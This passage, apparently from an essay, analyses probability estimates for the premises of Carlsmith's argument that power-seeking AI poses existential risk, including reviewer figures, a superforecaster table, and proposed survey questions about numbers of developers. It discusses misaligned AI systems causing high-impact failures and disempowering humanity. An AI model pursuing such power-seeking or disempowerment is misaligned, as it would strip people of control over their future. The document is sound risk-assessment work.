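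Aschenbrenner also answers a slightly different question from the one on the form. He says his 20% for disempowerment mostly counts cases that would be catastrophic and leaves out those where the systems in control are only subtly misaligned. He then gives the catastrophe premise 50%, partly because he thinks AI systems might have better values than people do. Together, the two figures give a 10% chance of catastrophe after high-impact failures. If he had counted the subtler cases, he might have reached the same 10% with 40% for disempowerment, which is Carlsmith's figure, and 25% for catastrophe.

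Kokotajlo has doubts about warning shots and civilisation's response, and his timelines are early, with a median of 2030. A poor response could result from many actors failing to coordinate, but also from one government ignoring its advisers. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to about 44%, while his overall estimate is 65%.

### The superforecasters

The 21 forecasters whose results Carlsmith added in October 2023 were *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The forecasting company Good Judgment ran the exercise, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for it. Good Judgment listed ten of the forecasters as AI experts and eleven as non-experts.

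They answered almost the same survey as the earlier reviewers, with the premises in the fuller wording of Carlsmith's chapter 8, including "collectively" and "in aggregate". The forecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters added their own judgements. After a last round of updates in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest forecast. Carlsmith (2023) reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

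| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The group's medians moved further from Carlsmith's estimates on every premise between the two rounds. This may be partly because forecasters were persuaded and partly because new ones joined, but readers can't tell from the medians how much each contributed.

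The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree less about high-impact failures than their estimates of 25% and 65% suggest. Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the superforecasters thought those premises more likely than he did. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with his 13.5%. Including the disempowerment premise makes the gap much wider, at about 0.5% against 5.4%. Even when the forecasters were working alone, the highest product of any one forecaster's estimates for premises 4 and 5 was 21%, compared with Carlsmith's 26%.

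The estimates drop from alignment difficulty to high-impact failures, and the argument has no separate premise about deployment between the two. A forecaster might put 58% on alignment being difficult and only 25% on high-impact failures because they expect nearly everyone to refuse to deploy unsafe systems. Another might expect careless companies to deploy them but think that somebody will catch each failure before the damage adds up to a trillion dollars. A third might picture the AI industry as one fairly prudent company. In his post, Carlsmith reports the figures and his reaction to them but doesn't go through the forecasters' reasons for the low estimates. A reader asks about those reasons in the comments, because the main disagreement seems to be over premises 4 and 5.

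Two of the forecasters in 2022 were certain that alignment would be difficult, but they disagreed about whether high-impact failures would follow. One was certain they would, while the other gave them a probability of 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

If ten developers could each independently cause a high-impact failure, each would need a failure chance of about one in a million for the total to be as low as the forecaster's one in 100,000. A chance that low is hard to believe for ten competing companies unless something prevents all of them from deploying, or their systems cannot do that much damage. The forecaster declined to publish a review, so we can't tell which explanation applies.

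Carlsmith writes that he has moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' estimates. He didn't move further because the written arguments he had read so far hadn't changed his mind much, he was unsure how far to trust forecasters on questions decades away, and he already knew that many thoughtful people worried less about AI than he did. He is particularly reluctant to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he sees as largely a question of ethics. His caution about distant forecasts is reasonable, but it also applies to his own estimates.

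To check whether splitting the argument into premises had lowered the result, the survey included a new question for forecasters on how the product of their six estimates compared with the probability they would have given directly. The group's medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of its median overall estimate of 1%. This is weak evidence that splitting lowered the result, because a group's medians need not multiply to its median overall estimate even if each member's own estimates do. Among the ten reviewers, for example, the two medians multiply to 36%, while the median of their individual products is 30%.

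### What a question about actors could reveal

The new question also included a warning that forecasters might overlook correlations between the premises. The warning didn't cover correlations between developers, and neither survey included a question about how many developers or defenders people had in mind. A forecaster who pictured one laboratory and another who pictured fifty could therefore give the same answers without noticing that they were describing different scenarios.

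Asking for each estimate twice, with ten capable developers and then with twenty, could show how forecasters combine the developers' risks. Suppose a forecaster gives high-impact failures a 65% chance with ten developers. If the forecaster treats each developer as an independent and equal risk, the estimate for twenty should be about 88%. If the forecaster thinks everything depends on whether one shared alignment method works, the estimate should stay at 65%.

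For disempowerment, estimates could even move in opposite directions as the number of actors grows. In the simple model with ten actors, the chance that a failure spreads, once at least one has happened, is about 16% if the defences are independent and 87% if they are identical. With twenty actors, the chance falls to about 3% if the defences are independent but rises to 92% if they are identical. Asking forecasters how their estimates would change with more actors could therefore show how they combined the actors, which a single estimate usually can't.
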